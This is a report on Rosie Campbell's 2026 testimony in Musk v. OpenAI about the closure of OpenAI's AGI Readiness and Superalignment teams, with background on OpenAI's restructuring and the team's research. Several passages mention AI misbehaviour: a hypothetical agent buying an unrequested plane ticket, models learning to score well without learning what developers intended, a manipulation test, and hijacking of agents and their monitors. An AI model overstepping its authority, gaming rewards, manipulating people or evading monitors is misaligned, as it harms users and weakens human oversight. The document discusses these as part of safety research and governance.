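# Rosie Campbell's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI on the disbanding of two AI safety teams

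## The lawsuit, OpenAI's structure and the witness

Rosie Campbell worked on safety and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. On 7 May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers called her to testify in his suit against the company before a federal jury in Oakland, California. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. She also said that it had disbanded two teams, AGI Readiness and Superalignment. AGI Readiness, her own team, studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual work). Superalignment worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury never ruled on the merits of his complaint.

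Musk could try to sue OpenAI for shifting from research to products because it began as a charity and a charity still formally controls it. Other technology companies often make the same shift without giving anyone grounds to sue.

### From charity to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". A nonprofit corporation has no owners, so at this stage the board controlled all of OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified on the same day as Campbell, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors owe care and loyalty to its mission, oversee its officers and can dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it. The money came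 from donors, chiefly Musk. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) puts his gifts at $38 million, while Musk says he gave at least $44 million, according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

By 2017 the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the AI they wanted to build. They broadly agreed on creating a for-profit entity but disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted control. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders thought no single person should control AGI. Musk left the board in February 2018.

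OpenAI created its profit-making subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board governed it, and investors' returns were capped so that they "couldn't make infinite profit", as Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put it in his opening statement. Molo also told the jury that there is nothing wrong with a nonprofit having such a subsidiary if it advances the mission. Musk therefore had to show that the business had stopped serving the charity, not just that it existed.

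Microsoft then invested $13 billion over a series of deals, including $10 billion in a single transaction in 2023. It received a claim on OpenAI's future revenue and access to its intellectual property, and it supplied much of the computing power that OpenAI needed. Molo argued that the licensing terms gave Microsoft control over much of what OpenAI had invented. The nonprofit's board kept formal control of the company, including the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and two of the directors who had opposed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Musk's lawyers emphasized Microsoft's part in his return. The episode suggests that the nonprofit could not make a removal last.

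OpenAI's leaders had planned to free the business from the nonprofit's board, but they gave up that plan in May 2025. On 28 October 2025 the company completed a different reorganization, which it called a "recapitalization". Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it came after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders.

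The restructure removed the ceiling on returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all investors now hold ordinary shares, which rise in value with the company. At closing, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and Fortune (2025) reported that this includes any AGI models that an independent panel verifies.

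The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the Group's shares but controls it through special voting rights, which let it alone appoint the Group's directors and replace them at any time. The weakness of this arrangement is that nearly all the directors responsible for protecting the charity from the company's commercial interests are also directors of the company. Under the October 2025 terms, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sits on the Group's board. Kolter attends that board as a non-voting observer and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the whole organization. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance, and it undertook to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

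Critics also asked whether the charity got a fair price. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued, in a post that Transformer cites, that a transaction at market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Schizer testified that in both 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without adequately evaluating what it got in return. On cross-examination, a defense lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Campbell's complaint did not depend on how much money the charity had, because she said that OpenAI had stopped doing a kind of work that the mission required.

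### What Musk alleged, and the trial

Musk first sued at the end of February 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court. His central allegation was that Altman and Brockman had agreed, when he funded OpenAI's creation, to keep it a nonprofit that would develop technology for the public's benefit (Beaty and O'Brien, 2024). He withdrew that suit and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024, against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and related entities. He later added Microsoft as an alleged accomplice.

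Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to freeze the company's restructuring while the case was pending. As Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported, she offered an early trial on the core claim instead, since the case as a whole was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, that left two claims for trial:

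- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk said that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose and that the defendants had put it to another use.
- **Unjust enrichment.** He said that Altman and Brockman had profited personally from the change. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust. He asked the court to return OpenAI to a nonprofit structure, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and order payment of around $130 billion to OpenAI's own charity.

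The defendants replied that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit, that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust, and that OpenAI had spent them years before he sued. They also said that he wanted to hinder a competitor to xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023.

Campbell's evidence was relevant to the first claim, but only indirectly. If the charitable purpose was to develop AGI safely and for everyone, closing the teams that studied how to do that might indicate that the defendants had used the charity's resources for something else. But a charity can reorganize its staff badly, or for reasons unrelated to profit, without betraying any donor. Musk's lawyers needed her account as part of a pattern that included the Microsoft deals and the board's distrust of Altman.

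The parties chose a nine-person advisory jury on 27 April 2026. Its verdict would guide the judge, who would make the final decision. Opening statements came on 28 April, and Musk testified from that day until 30 April. The court generally sat from Monday to Thursday, and the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) announced that the public could listen live from 4 May. Campbell appeared on Thursday 7 May, the eighth day, along with Schizer and a video deposition from McCauley. Altman took the stand on 12 May. Both sides rested on 13 May, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and closing arguments followed on 14 May. The verdict came on Monday 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, and AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. A finding for Musk would have opened a second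 phase on remedies.

### Campbell's three and a half years at OpenAI

Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, which outside developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. She then moved to the Policy Research team, where she worked closely with Miles Brundage, who later led AGI Readiness. Some press accounts of the trial shortened this to say that she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021. By her own account, she started in product safety and came to questions about AGI later. She had therefore done some of the product-side work that OpenAI might offer as a substitute for the teams it closed.

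Business Insider called Rosie Campbell a safety researcher in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. That is fair if "safety" includes policy. Her subjects included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of "agentic" systems (AI that carries out tasks with little supervision) and whether AI systems might be sentient.

Campbell left in late 2024, after Brundage had gone and OpenAI had dissolved the team. In a warm farewell message to colleagues, she wrote that she was glad the company had supported neglected and slightly odd policy research, and sorry that she no longer saw a place there to continue it. She also wrote that some of the changes over the previous year had unsettled her. She urged colleagues to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's current approach to safety would not be enough for the far more powerful systems that might arrive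 within the decade.

That message predates her testimony by about a year and a half and contains much the same complaint, so it is hard to argue that Musk's lawyers came up with it. As a policy researcher, Campbell could say what happened to her team and what work she could no longer do, but she was less well placed to say why executives made the decision. She testified about what she had seen, not as an expert. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and the computer scientist Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour for their expert opinions.

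### What counts as safety work

People in the courtroom used "AGI" loosely. Musk told jurors that it meant the point at which AI becomes as smart as any human or smarter. A news report that Wang carries describes it as technology that surpasses humans at many tasks, a much lower standard that AI arguably met some time ago. The term usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, which falls between those two definitions. The threshold matters commercially as well as philosophically, which is why the 2025 agreement with Microsoft provides for a panel to verify it.

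*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend and stay under human control. Developers train a model, largely by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. A model can learn to score well without learning what its developers wanted. Alignment gets harder when a model produces work that people cannot easily check.

*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A laboratory's supply is limited, and chips running a safety experiment can't be used at the same time to train the next product or answer customers' queries. Teams therefore compete for compute, and a team's share is a fair measure of how high a priority it is for the laboratory.

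"Safety" at an AI company covers several kinds of work, and most of the argument over Campbell's testimony is about whether one kind can replace another.

Superalignment did technical safety research, which aims to develop techniques that developers can apply to future models. For example, a researcher might ask how people could supervise a model that writes code too complex for them to review, then train models under different schemes and measure which catches more hidden errors. This work needs a lot of compute, may take years, and may fail.

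AGI policy researchers study what a company, a government or a society should do as AGI approaches, a question that experiments on a model cannot settle. Campbell told the jury that her team worried particularly about concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability. This research needs little compute, but the researchers need access to the company's plans, and its leaders must be willing to hear unwelcome advice.

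Before a company releases a particular model, testers check, for example, whether it gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. The company then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. This testing follows the product's schedule and protects the people who will use that model or suffer from its misuse.

A company could do this last job well and still have no method for controlling a much more capable successor, and no view on who ought to control it. Years of good alignment research also won't reveal a dangerous flaw in next month's model if nobody tests it. In practice, these kinds of work overlap. Campbell worked on tests for dangerous capabilities while she was a policy researcher, because somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to test for, and a technique that begins as long-term research may end up in an ordinary product. OpenAI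 could therefore argue in good faith that work continued after it disbanded a team. Assessing that argument requires knowing which work continued, who did it and how much compute they had.

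## What Campbell told the jury, and what she conceded

Campbell took the stand just after jurors had watched more of Helen Toner's recorded deposition. A Bay City News report in The Mendocino Voice (2026) covers Campbell's direct examination by Musk's lawyers and cross-examination by OpenAI's. Business Insider also covered her testimony, in a report that Slashdot excerpted, and The Verge's Elizabeth Lopatto posted reactions in live updates as Campbell spoke (Field and Lopatto, 2026). All three outlets mostly paraphrased her, quoting only two sentences at any length and a few phrases. The harshest wording in the coverage comes from reporters.

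### Direct examination

Campbell said OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her. According to Slashdot's excerpt, long-term safety work drew her in from the start, although Lopatto's posts place her first on the "applied" team. The posts add that she moved to research because it was "more interesting" to think about policy and what to do if AGI arrived. She told the jury that over her years there the company's focus shifted from research toward commercial products.

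Neither The Mendocino Voice nor Business Insider reports any figure from her for the size of this change, such as numbers of staff or shares of compute. Her account was an impression, though she was well placed to form one because she had worked on both product safety and policy, and was at OpenAI before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But someone who has moved from a product team to a research team tends to notice when research loses ground, while a colleague who had moved the other way might have remembered the same years as the time when OpenAI finally built a product people used.

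She then described the two long-term safety teams. According to The Mendocino Voice, she was speaking of 2024. Business Insider reports that OpenAI already had both teams earlier, when she started work, one for aligning AI with human values and the other, hers, for preparing the world for superhuman AI.

This can't describe Superalignment, because OpenAI created that team in 2023, two years after she joined. She may have meant earlier groups that did similar work. Business Insider did not name the teams, and Campbell herself came to AGI Readiness through a group called Policy Research.

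OpenAI founded Superalignment after ChatGPT had already made it a consumer company, then closed the team within a year. Business Insider summed up Campbell's account as a slow erosion of the company's safety teams, but long-term safety work did not simply shrink from 2021 onward, because OpenAI added to it during its commercial boom.

Campbell also worried about the board. After Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, OpenAI replaced the two independent directors who had resigned, and she told the jury that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience". The board would have to notice if managers neglected safety, so her remark supported Musk's wider argument that oversight was weak. But in August 2024, while Campbell still worked at OpenAI, the board did gain a director with that background: Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI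 had closed Superalignment three months earlier, so her complaint may well hold for the board at the time of the closure.

The Mendocino Voice reports that at the end of 2024 OpenAI told Campbell it was going to dissolve both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. AGI Readiness did end late that year, in October, but Superalignment had ended in May. Campbell may have run the two events together on the stand, but it seems more likely that the reporter did so when condensing her answers, since she was working at OpenAI in May, when the end of Superalignment was public news. A juror who heard the story as The Mendocino Voice printed it would have pictured a single decision to clear out long-term safety work, when OpenAI actually made two decisions five months apart.

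OpenAI let members of the teams look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell said about half of her team left instead, Business Insider reported. That share is hard to weigh without knowing the team's size. It also implies that roughly half stayed, and they may have continued some of their old work in their new jobs. Campbell saw no opening to do the work she wanted, and she left.

Campbell concluded that without such work OpenAI would find it "difficult to achieve the mission". Business Insider makes the much stronger claim that she believed OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety, under a heading that says she quit over safety. Her own sentence is about the work of two teams, and someone could agree with it and still think that OpenAI tested its products carefully. Business Insider's wording also covers product testing, so a single well-run release review would count against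 it.

The difference also affects how much other testimony conflicts with hers. Kolter told the jury on 12 May that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. His testimony directly contradicts the belief Business Insider attributes to Campbell. It barely conflicts with her own words, because Kolter arrived after Superalignment had closed and overlapped with her for only a few months.

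### Whether the mission needs massive compute

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI requires massive amounts of compute, such as the compute Microsoft supplied. The question began an argument that OpenAI has to court investors and sell products to fulfill its mission of bringing about beneficial AGI, because building AGI takes more compute than donors will pay for. If that is right, the turn toward products that Campbell described is no evidence that OpenAI betrayed its mission.

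She accepted part of it. Commercial AI products do need computing power, she acknowledged, but it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

The Mendocino Voice's wording implies that the mission might not need computing power. Campbell may have meant that the mission does not need commercial products, which is easier to defend because a laboratory can in principle pay for its chips with gifts or government money. Five days later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar argument to Altman, pointing out that Stanford had recently raised more than $3 billion from donors in a year. Altman answered that nothing he could have done would have put much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. Molo's example also shows how hard it would have been to rely on donors, since Stanford's total was less than a third of what Microsoft put into OpenAI in one transaction in 2023.

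If Campbell did mean compute itself, her answer depends on what the mission is. An organization could work on making AGI benefit everyone without building it, by advising governments or studying how to share the gains. Campbell's own team needed very few chips. She had taken this broader view of the mission before, when she reminded colleagues in her 2024 farewell message that "the mission is not simply to 'build AGI'".

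The other team, Superalignment, had to train and test large models for its research, so half of the work whose loss Campbell regretted depended on the resource she said the mission might not need. OpenAI's leaders had also believed for years that they needed outside money. Altman testified that after an OpenAI system won a competition in the video game Dota 2, he and Musk agreed that they needed more funding for compute. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI finished its case with recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley and from Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, to show that its leaders considered massive outside investment necessary. McCauley was an effective choice because she had voted to dismiss Altman, and Musk's side had relied on her too.

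After this exchange, Campbell has little room to argue that seeking investors or selling products was in itself a departure from the mission. She can still argue that OpenAI got the money and the chips and then stopped doing some of the work they were supposed to make possible. That argument is strongest for AGI Readiness, because the team used so little compute that OpenAI can't have closed it to save compute.

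### The letter for Altman's return

In November 2023, Campbell signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. This was awkward for a witness called to show that OpenAI had gone wrong under him. Business Insider does not report which side brought up the letter. OpenAI's lawyers had an obvious reason to, but lawyers sometimes raise a damaging fact with their own witness so that she can explain it before the other side asks.

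Campbell said she signed only because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to be devoted to AI safety. At the time, she understood his return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate".

People much closer to the events described the danger in similar terms. Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" when the board dismissed Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Field and Lopatto reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury he had tried to make sure Altman and Brockman joined Microsoft instead of starting a new competitor. If they had gone, many of their colleagues would probably have followed. Ilya Sutskever also signed a petition for Altman's return, even though he had been the first to take serious concerns about Altman to Toner, so signing did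 not necessarily show trust in Altman.

Her explanation is still a later account of her own motives, and other people who wanted Altman back had different ones. Murati objected that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust when it dismissed him. Microsoft was also not the only possible destination. Toner testified that the board had discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Someone who cared mainly about safety might have preferred that, although there is no reason to think a policy researcher knew about it at the time.

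The letter doesn't contradict Campbell's main claim. She had to choose between two outcomes and picked the one she thought less bad for safety, and OpenAI closed both teams only afterward. Her signature does rule out a version of her story in which she had already given up on OpenAI by 2023. Her farewell message fits this timing, since the unsettling shifts it describes over roughly the previous year would have begun around the time of the crisis. Altman's return, which she had asked for, also brought in the new directors whose safety experience she doubted.

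### The comparison with xAI

Campbell also told the jury that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This is consistent with the rest of her testimony, because a company can do less long-term safety work than it used to and still do more than a competitor. Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust did not depend on whether xAI was better.

The answer hurt Musk on the question of motive. In late April, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had spent hours suggesting that Musk worried about AI safety mostly when somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Axios noted that nobody at the trial that week had mentioned the record of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had posted racist messages, made nonconsensual images of adults and generated explicit images of children. A week later, Campbell,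 whom Musk's own lawyers had called as a witness, gave Savitt the comparison he needed.

OpenAI had a second witness on this subject, its chief futurist, Josh Achiam. He testified on 13 May about a staff meeting in February 2018 where Musk explained his departure. Achiam said he had challenged Musk's apparent plan to race toward AGI, which struck him as "obviously unsafe and reckless", and that Musk called him a jackass. Achiam had direct knowledge of the episode, but he also had a large stake in OpenAI, worth more than $50 million according to KTVU and more than $10 million according to The American Bazaar. Campbell is more persuasive on this point because she no longer worked for OpenAI, the company her answer helped, even though she was judging xAI from outside and neither Business Insider nor The Mendocino Voice reports her reasons.

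The answer also helps her credibility in general, because a witness who had come to say whatever suited Musk would have avoided giving it.

### What she had said before the trial

Campbell's 2024 farewell message is the best check on whether her story changed, and it closely matches her testimony on why she left OpenAI. She wrote that after Brundage left and AGI Readiness ended, she believed she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI more effectively outside the company. She told the jury that the company no longer had a place for the work she wanted to do.

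The match is looser on commercialization. Campbell's message never mentions revenue, investors or Microsoft. The closest she comes is asking colleagues to act with gravity because "what we're building is not just another tech product". She doesn't name Superalignment or the board either, and she says that change is inevitable with growth. She regrets the lost work and the departure of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture.

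Campbell's goodbye message may have said less than her testimony because people rarely make accusations in a note to colleagues, and lawyers ask about things a note leaves out. The message is good evidence that she left because her team was closed and that she already had doubts about OpenAI's direction. But it is weak evidence that she blamed commercial products in 2024, which is the part of her testimony that Musk's lawyers needed most.

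Campbell took a public position in the case on 11 April 2025, when she and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to file an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders to a lawsuit offer the court information or argument. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the motion for them. Most of the group had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), which lists Campbell as Rosemary Campbell. The others were Steven Adler, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu.

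At that time OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The former employees argued in their brief that this would "fundamentally violate" the mission, because the charity would no longer oversee the company developing the AI, as Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* reported. They said executives had repeatedly told staff that the structure was important to carrying out the mission. They also said it had helped with recruitment, and that many people had joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them. Their account resembles Musk's own complaint, except that they had given OpenAI years of work, rather than donations, because of what it said it was.

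OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It said the business would become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and xAI already were, and added that some of the signatories now worked at Anthropic. The comparison is limited because neither of those companies began as a charity. OpenAI's better argument was that it had to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise money from investors, and that the nonprofit would hold a stake that grew more valuable with the company. A $40 billion funding round depended on finishing the change by the end of the year.

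Less than a month later OpenAI gave up the plan and the nonprofit kept formal control, so the brief's central demand had lost much of its force by the time Campbell testified. In 2025 she and the others had argued about who should control the company. In court in 2026, she instead described work that the company had stopped doing while the nonprofit was still in control. The two positions are consistent, but OpenAI can less easily answer the second by pointing to its legal structure.

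Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, used the harshest language in the 2025 filing. In his own attached declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" and described OpenAI's charter, its public statement of principles, as a smoke screen for attracting idealistic staff. Neither Business Insider nor The Mendocino Voice reports that Campbell accused Altman of dishonesty on the stand, which sets her apart from McCauley and Markov.

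A skeptical juror could reasonably have seen Campbell as an advocate, because she had publicly backed one side of the lawsuit a year before she testified. Money probably did not explain her position. Markov told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that a Musk victory could cost him a lot. The two court reports don't mention whether Campbell held shares, but any she held would have given her a reason to stay quiet.

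### Skepticism in the courtroom

Lopatto wrote that she was having a hard time taking Campbell seriously, partly because Lopatto does not believe in AGI. She thinks that OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness just as nearly everyone was realizing that AGI was impossible, and that preparing for something that will never arrive makes little sense.

AI's progress since 2024 has gone against the view that AGI is a fantasy, and OpenAI never held that view. In closing arguments, its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the Foundation would use its roughly $200 billion in assets "to help AGI turn out well for humanity". Since OpenAI expects AGI, it can't defend closing a team by calling AGI a fantasy.

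Lopatto's other, better objection was about relevance. Campbell had not been a director or an executive, and she had not witnessed any decision that affected Musk's donations. Lopatto thought the previous day's testimony from Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Musk's children, had established that those donations had no known conditions. OpenAI's lawyer evidently also doubted Campbell's relevance. The lawyer asked her whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, then withdrew the question when Musk's team objected.

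Campbell had no evidence about whether Musk's gifts had come with conditions. Her testimony did bear on whether OpenAI had used the money for something else, because a jury can't decide whether an organization has abandoned its purpose without hearing what work it still does. Her evidence therefore mattered only if the jury first accepted Musk's account of his gifts, which Lopatto thought it had no reason to do.

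The timing is a further problem, which Lopatto did not mention. Musk first sued in February 2024, before either team had closed, and he filed the federal case in August, two months before AGI Readiness ended. The closures can't have been his original complaint. At most they were later signs of a change that, on his account, had begun years earlier.

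## The AGI Readiness team: its work and how it was dissolved

Campbell's team mostly advised OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage called advising the company's executives and board on AGI readiness "essentially my dream job". He defined readiness as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for people's benefit. He asked whether OpenAI was ready and whether the rest of the world was, including how governments should regulate OpenAI.

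An advisory team can change decisions only by persuading the people who make them or by designing procedures that other teams adopt. Brundage wrote that he had told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He did not describe the gaps or name a launch that his advice had changed, so outsiders can't judge how persuasive he was, though they can more easily trace the team's procedures.

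### From Policy Research to AGI Readiness

Brundage joined OpenAI's Policy team as a research scientist in 2018, later headed Policy Research, and then became Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He credited the two groups he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming program and driving its first several system cards. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to give dangerous instructions, so that the developer can fix the weakness or hold the model back. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its risks and how it was tested. Both can influence a release because they give executives a specific failure to address, which is harder to dismiss just before a launch than a general warning about misuse.

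The two groups also published research on language models' effects on society, the regulation of the most advanced AI, and "compute governance", the use of controls on AI chips as a policy tool. For a time, AGI Readiness included a team of economists under Pamela Mishkin.

By late 2024, Brundage's job had narrowed from developing safety tests and studying current AI policy to working exclusively on a possible superhuman AGI, Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. OpenAI had also hired senior people with government and political experience. Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, had led its early outreach to governments, and Chris Lehane, a political operative, had become head of global affairs. Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, was about to take over Mishkin's group.

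Meyer suggested that Brundage had been "layered", a Silicon Valley term for when a growing company hires senior staff who take over parts of early employees' jobs. He thought losing the economists might have finally prompted Brundage to leave. Brundage never said so and did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment, but OpenAI was growing fast enough for layering to happen. Obsolete's *End of an Era* put its headcount at 1,700, nearly 1,000 more than at the time of Altman's dismissal a year earlier.

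This history matters for Campbell's testimony because OpenAI had already moved some of the AGI Readiness team's more practical work elsewhere before closing it. The team kept the long-range questions, which a product team had little reason to take up.

### Rules for AI agents

In late 2023, OpenAI published a white paper about AI agents. Brundage was one of its three lead authors, and Campbell, Mishkin and Steven Adler, who later worked on AGI readiness, contributed. More than one team worked on the paper. Its first author, Yonadav Shavit, belonged to the policy planning team in global affairs, as OpenAI noted when he gave a talk about it.

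*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user outside Japan who asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let it spend money. The airline could also have required a human's consent. Each can blame the others because any of them could have prevented the loss.

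The paper proposed that society agree in advance on what a careful developer, deployer and user should do, so that people could tell who had fallen short when an AI agent caused harm. It also proposed that at least one person or legal entity be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

They suggested seven practices, starting with testing whether an agent suits its task. This is difficult because small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. The second practice is to require human approval for high-stakes actions and forbid some actions entirely. But a user who has to approve dozens of actions an hour will soon approve them without reading them.

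Developers should also give agents cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money. Deployers should let users see what an agent did and why. Few people will read long logs, so a second AI system could monitor the first. This could double the cost of running the agent, which tempts competing companies to skimp on monitoring. A malicious message that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor that reads it.

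The last two practices are for when prevention fails. An agent could carry an identifier that lets others trace it to a responsible person, and users should always be able to shut it down, along with any other agents it has started. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause trouble. If it has sent two of five meeting invitations, for example, somebody has to tell the two recipients that the meeting may not happen. The paper therefore suggested that agents prepare a fallback before they begin.

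Shavit and colleagues wrote that their proposed practices were not enough to deal with the risks of existing systems, let alone catastrophic risks from advanced ones, and the practices did not cover how to stop attackers from hijacking agents. They followed each practice with a list of open questions and made no strong recommendation about who should be liable. The paper was most useful for pointing out problems that no single company could solve. If one software firm lets agents write code without human review, its competitors may feel they have to do the same, however thoroughly they test their own agents, and all of them may end up with insecure code that none of them wanted.

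OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the subject through a program it has since closed. Governments have taken up some of the paper's agenda. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists guidance on agents from Singapore's media and technology regulator, and joint guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency and other members of the Five Eyes alliance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found that different countries were identifying similar principles and that leading laboratories had independently built similar controls, but that governance still lagged behind the autonomy developers were giving agents.

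None of this shows that the white paper caused the later rules, since many of its ideas come from ordinary security engineering and other people would probably have reached them anyway. But the white paper addressed the problem at a time when, by its own account, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Such research has to start early because companies and governments need time to agree on rules before agents are widely used.

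### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The Policy team also tried to identify potentially dangerous capabilities in models. Developers do not automatically learn about these by training a model, because it may pick up skills that nobody set out to teach it. Sherburn, a contract research engineer for the team, helped build its Dangerous Capability Evaluations project, which Altman mentioned at a Senate hearing.

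One of Sherburn's tests, MakeMeSay, measures manipulation. In a conversation, the model under test tries to get a second model, which stands in for a person, to say a secret codeword without realizing what is going on. Another test, Human-Relative MLAgentBench, measures how well a model can do AI research and development. A model that is good at this could speed up the creation of more capable successors. Adler led his team's evaluations in both areas, and according to MATS's *Steven Adler*, many of them are open source, so other developers can run them.

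MakeMeSay is a narrow test. A model may beat another model at a word game without being able to talk a wary person out of their savings, and it may be dangerous in other ways even if it loses. The test is useful because researchers can repeat it on each new model and see whether the score rises.

OpenAI kept this kind of testing and made it a formal part of its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to track severe risks. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped biology experts and students with tasks involved in creating a biological threat. It found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the framework's high-risk level for biology and was increasing its safety testing in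 response.

Dangerous capability testing could continue after the policy group that worked on it was dissolved because a company can tie the results to a threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, somebody has to respond. AGI Readiness also worked on questions that don't produce a score, including the concern about power that Campbell described in court.

### Concentrations of power

Campbell's team feared that a few companies would control most AI capability. Those companies might then gain enormous economic and political influence, even if their AI did exactly what they asked. Alignment research would not solve this problem and could make it worse by giving those companies more reliable control over their systems.

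In his departure post, Brundage wrote that spreading AI development across many organizations reduces the risk that one of them gains too much power, but also spreads safety and security experts more thinly. Putting everyone in one project would do the opposite. He raised the idea of letting several countries veto very large uses of compute, so that a few projects could pool their safety experts without any single country having sole control, but admitted that this might be difficult to put into practice.

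He also worried about unequal access. Free users had briefly been able to use GPT-4o while it was the best model on sale, but he expected the gap between free and paying users to widen as companies sold extra computing time to customers who could afford it. The agents paper raised a related concern that large firms can afford to run more agents than small ones.

OpenAI had a conflict of interest here, because it was one of the companies that might become too powerful. A team inside it could see plans that outsiders could not and raise the issue directly with the board. But the team's members worked for OpenAI, and the company reviewed what they published. Brundage said he left partly because of the publishing constraints and the difficulty of being impartial about an employer.

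### October 2024

Brundage announced his resignation on Wednesday 23 October 2024, in a message to colleagues and a longer public post. His last day would be that Friday. He also announced that the economists, who had until recently been part of AGI Readiness, would move under Chatterji, and that the other members would go to various teams. He was working with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building.

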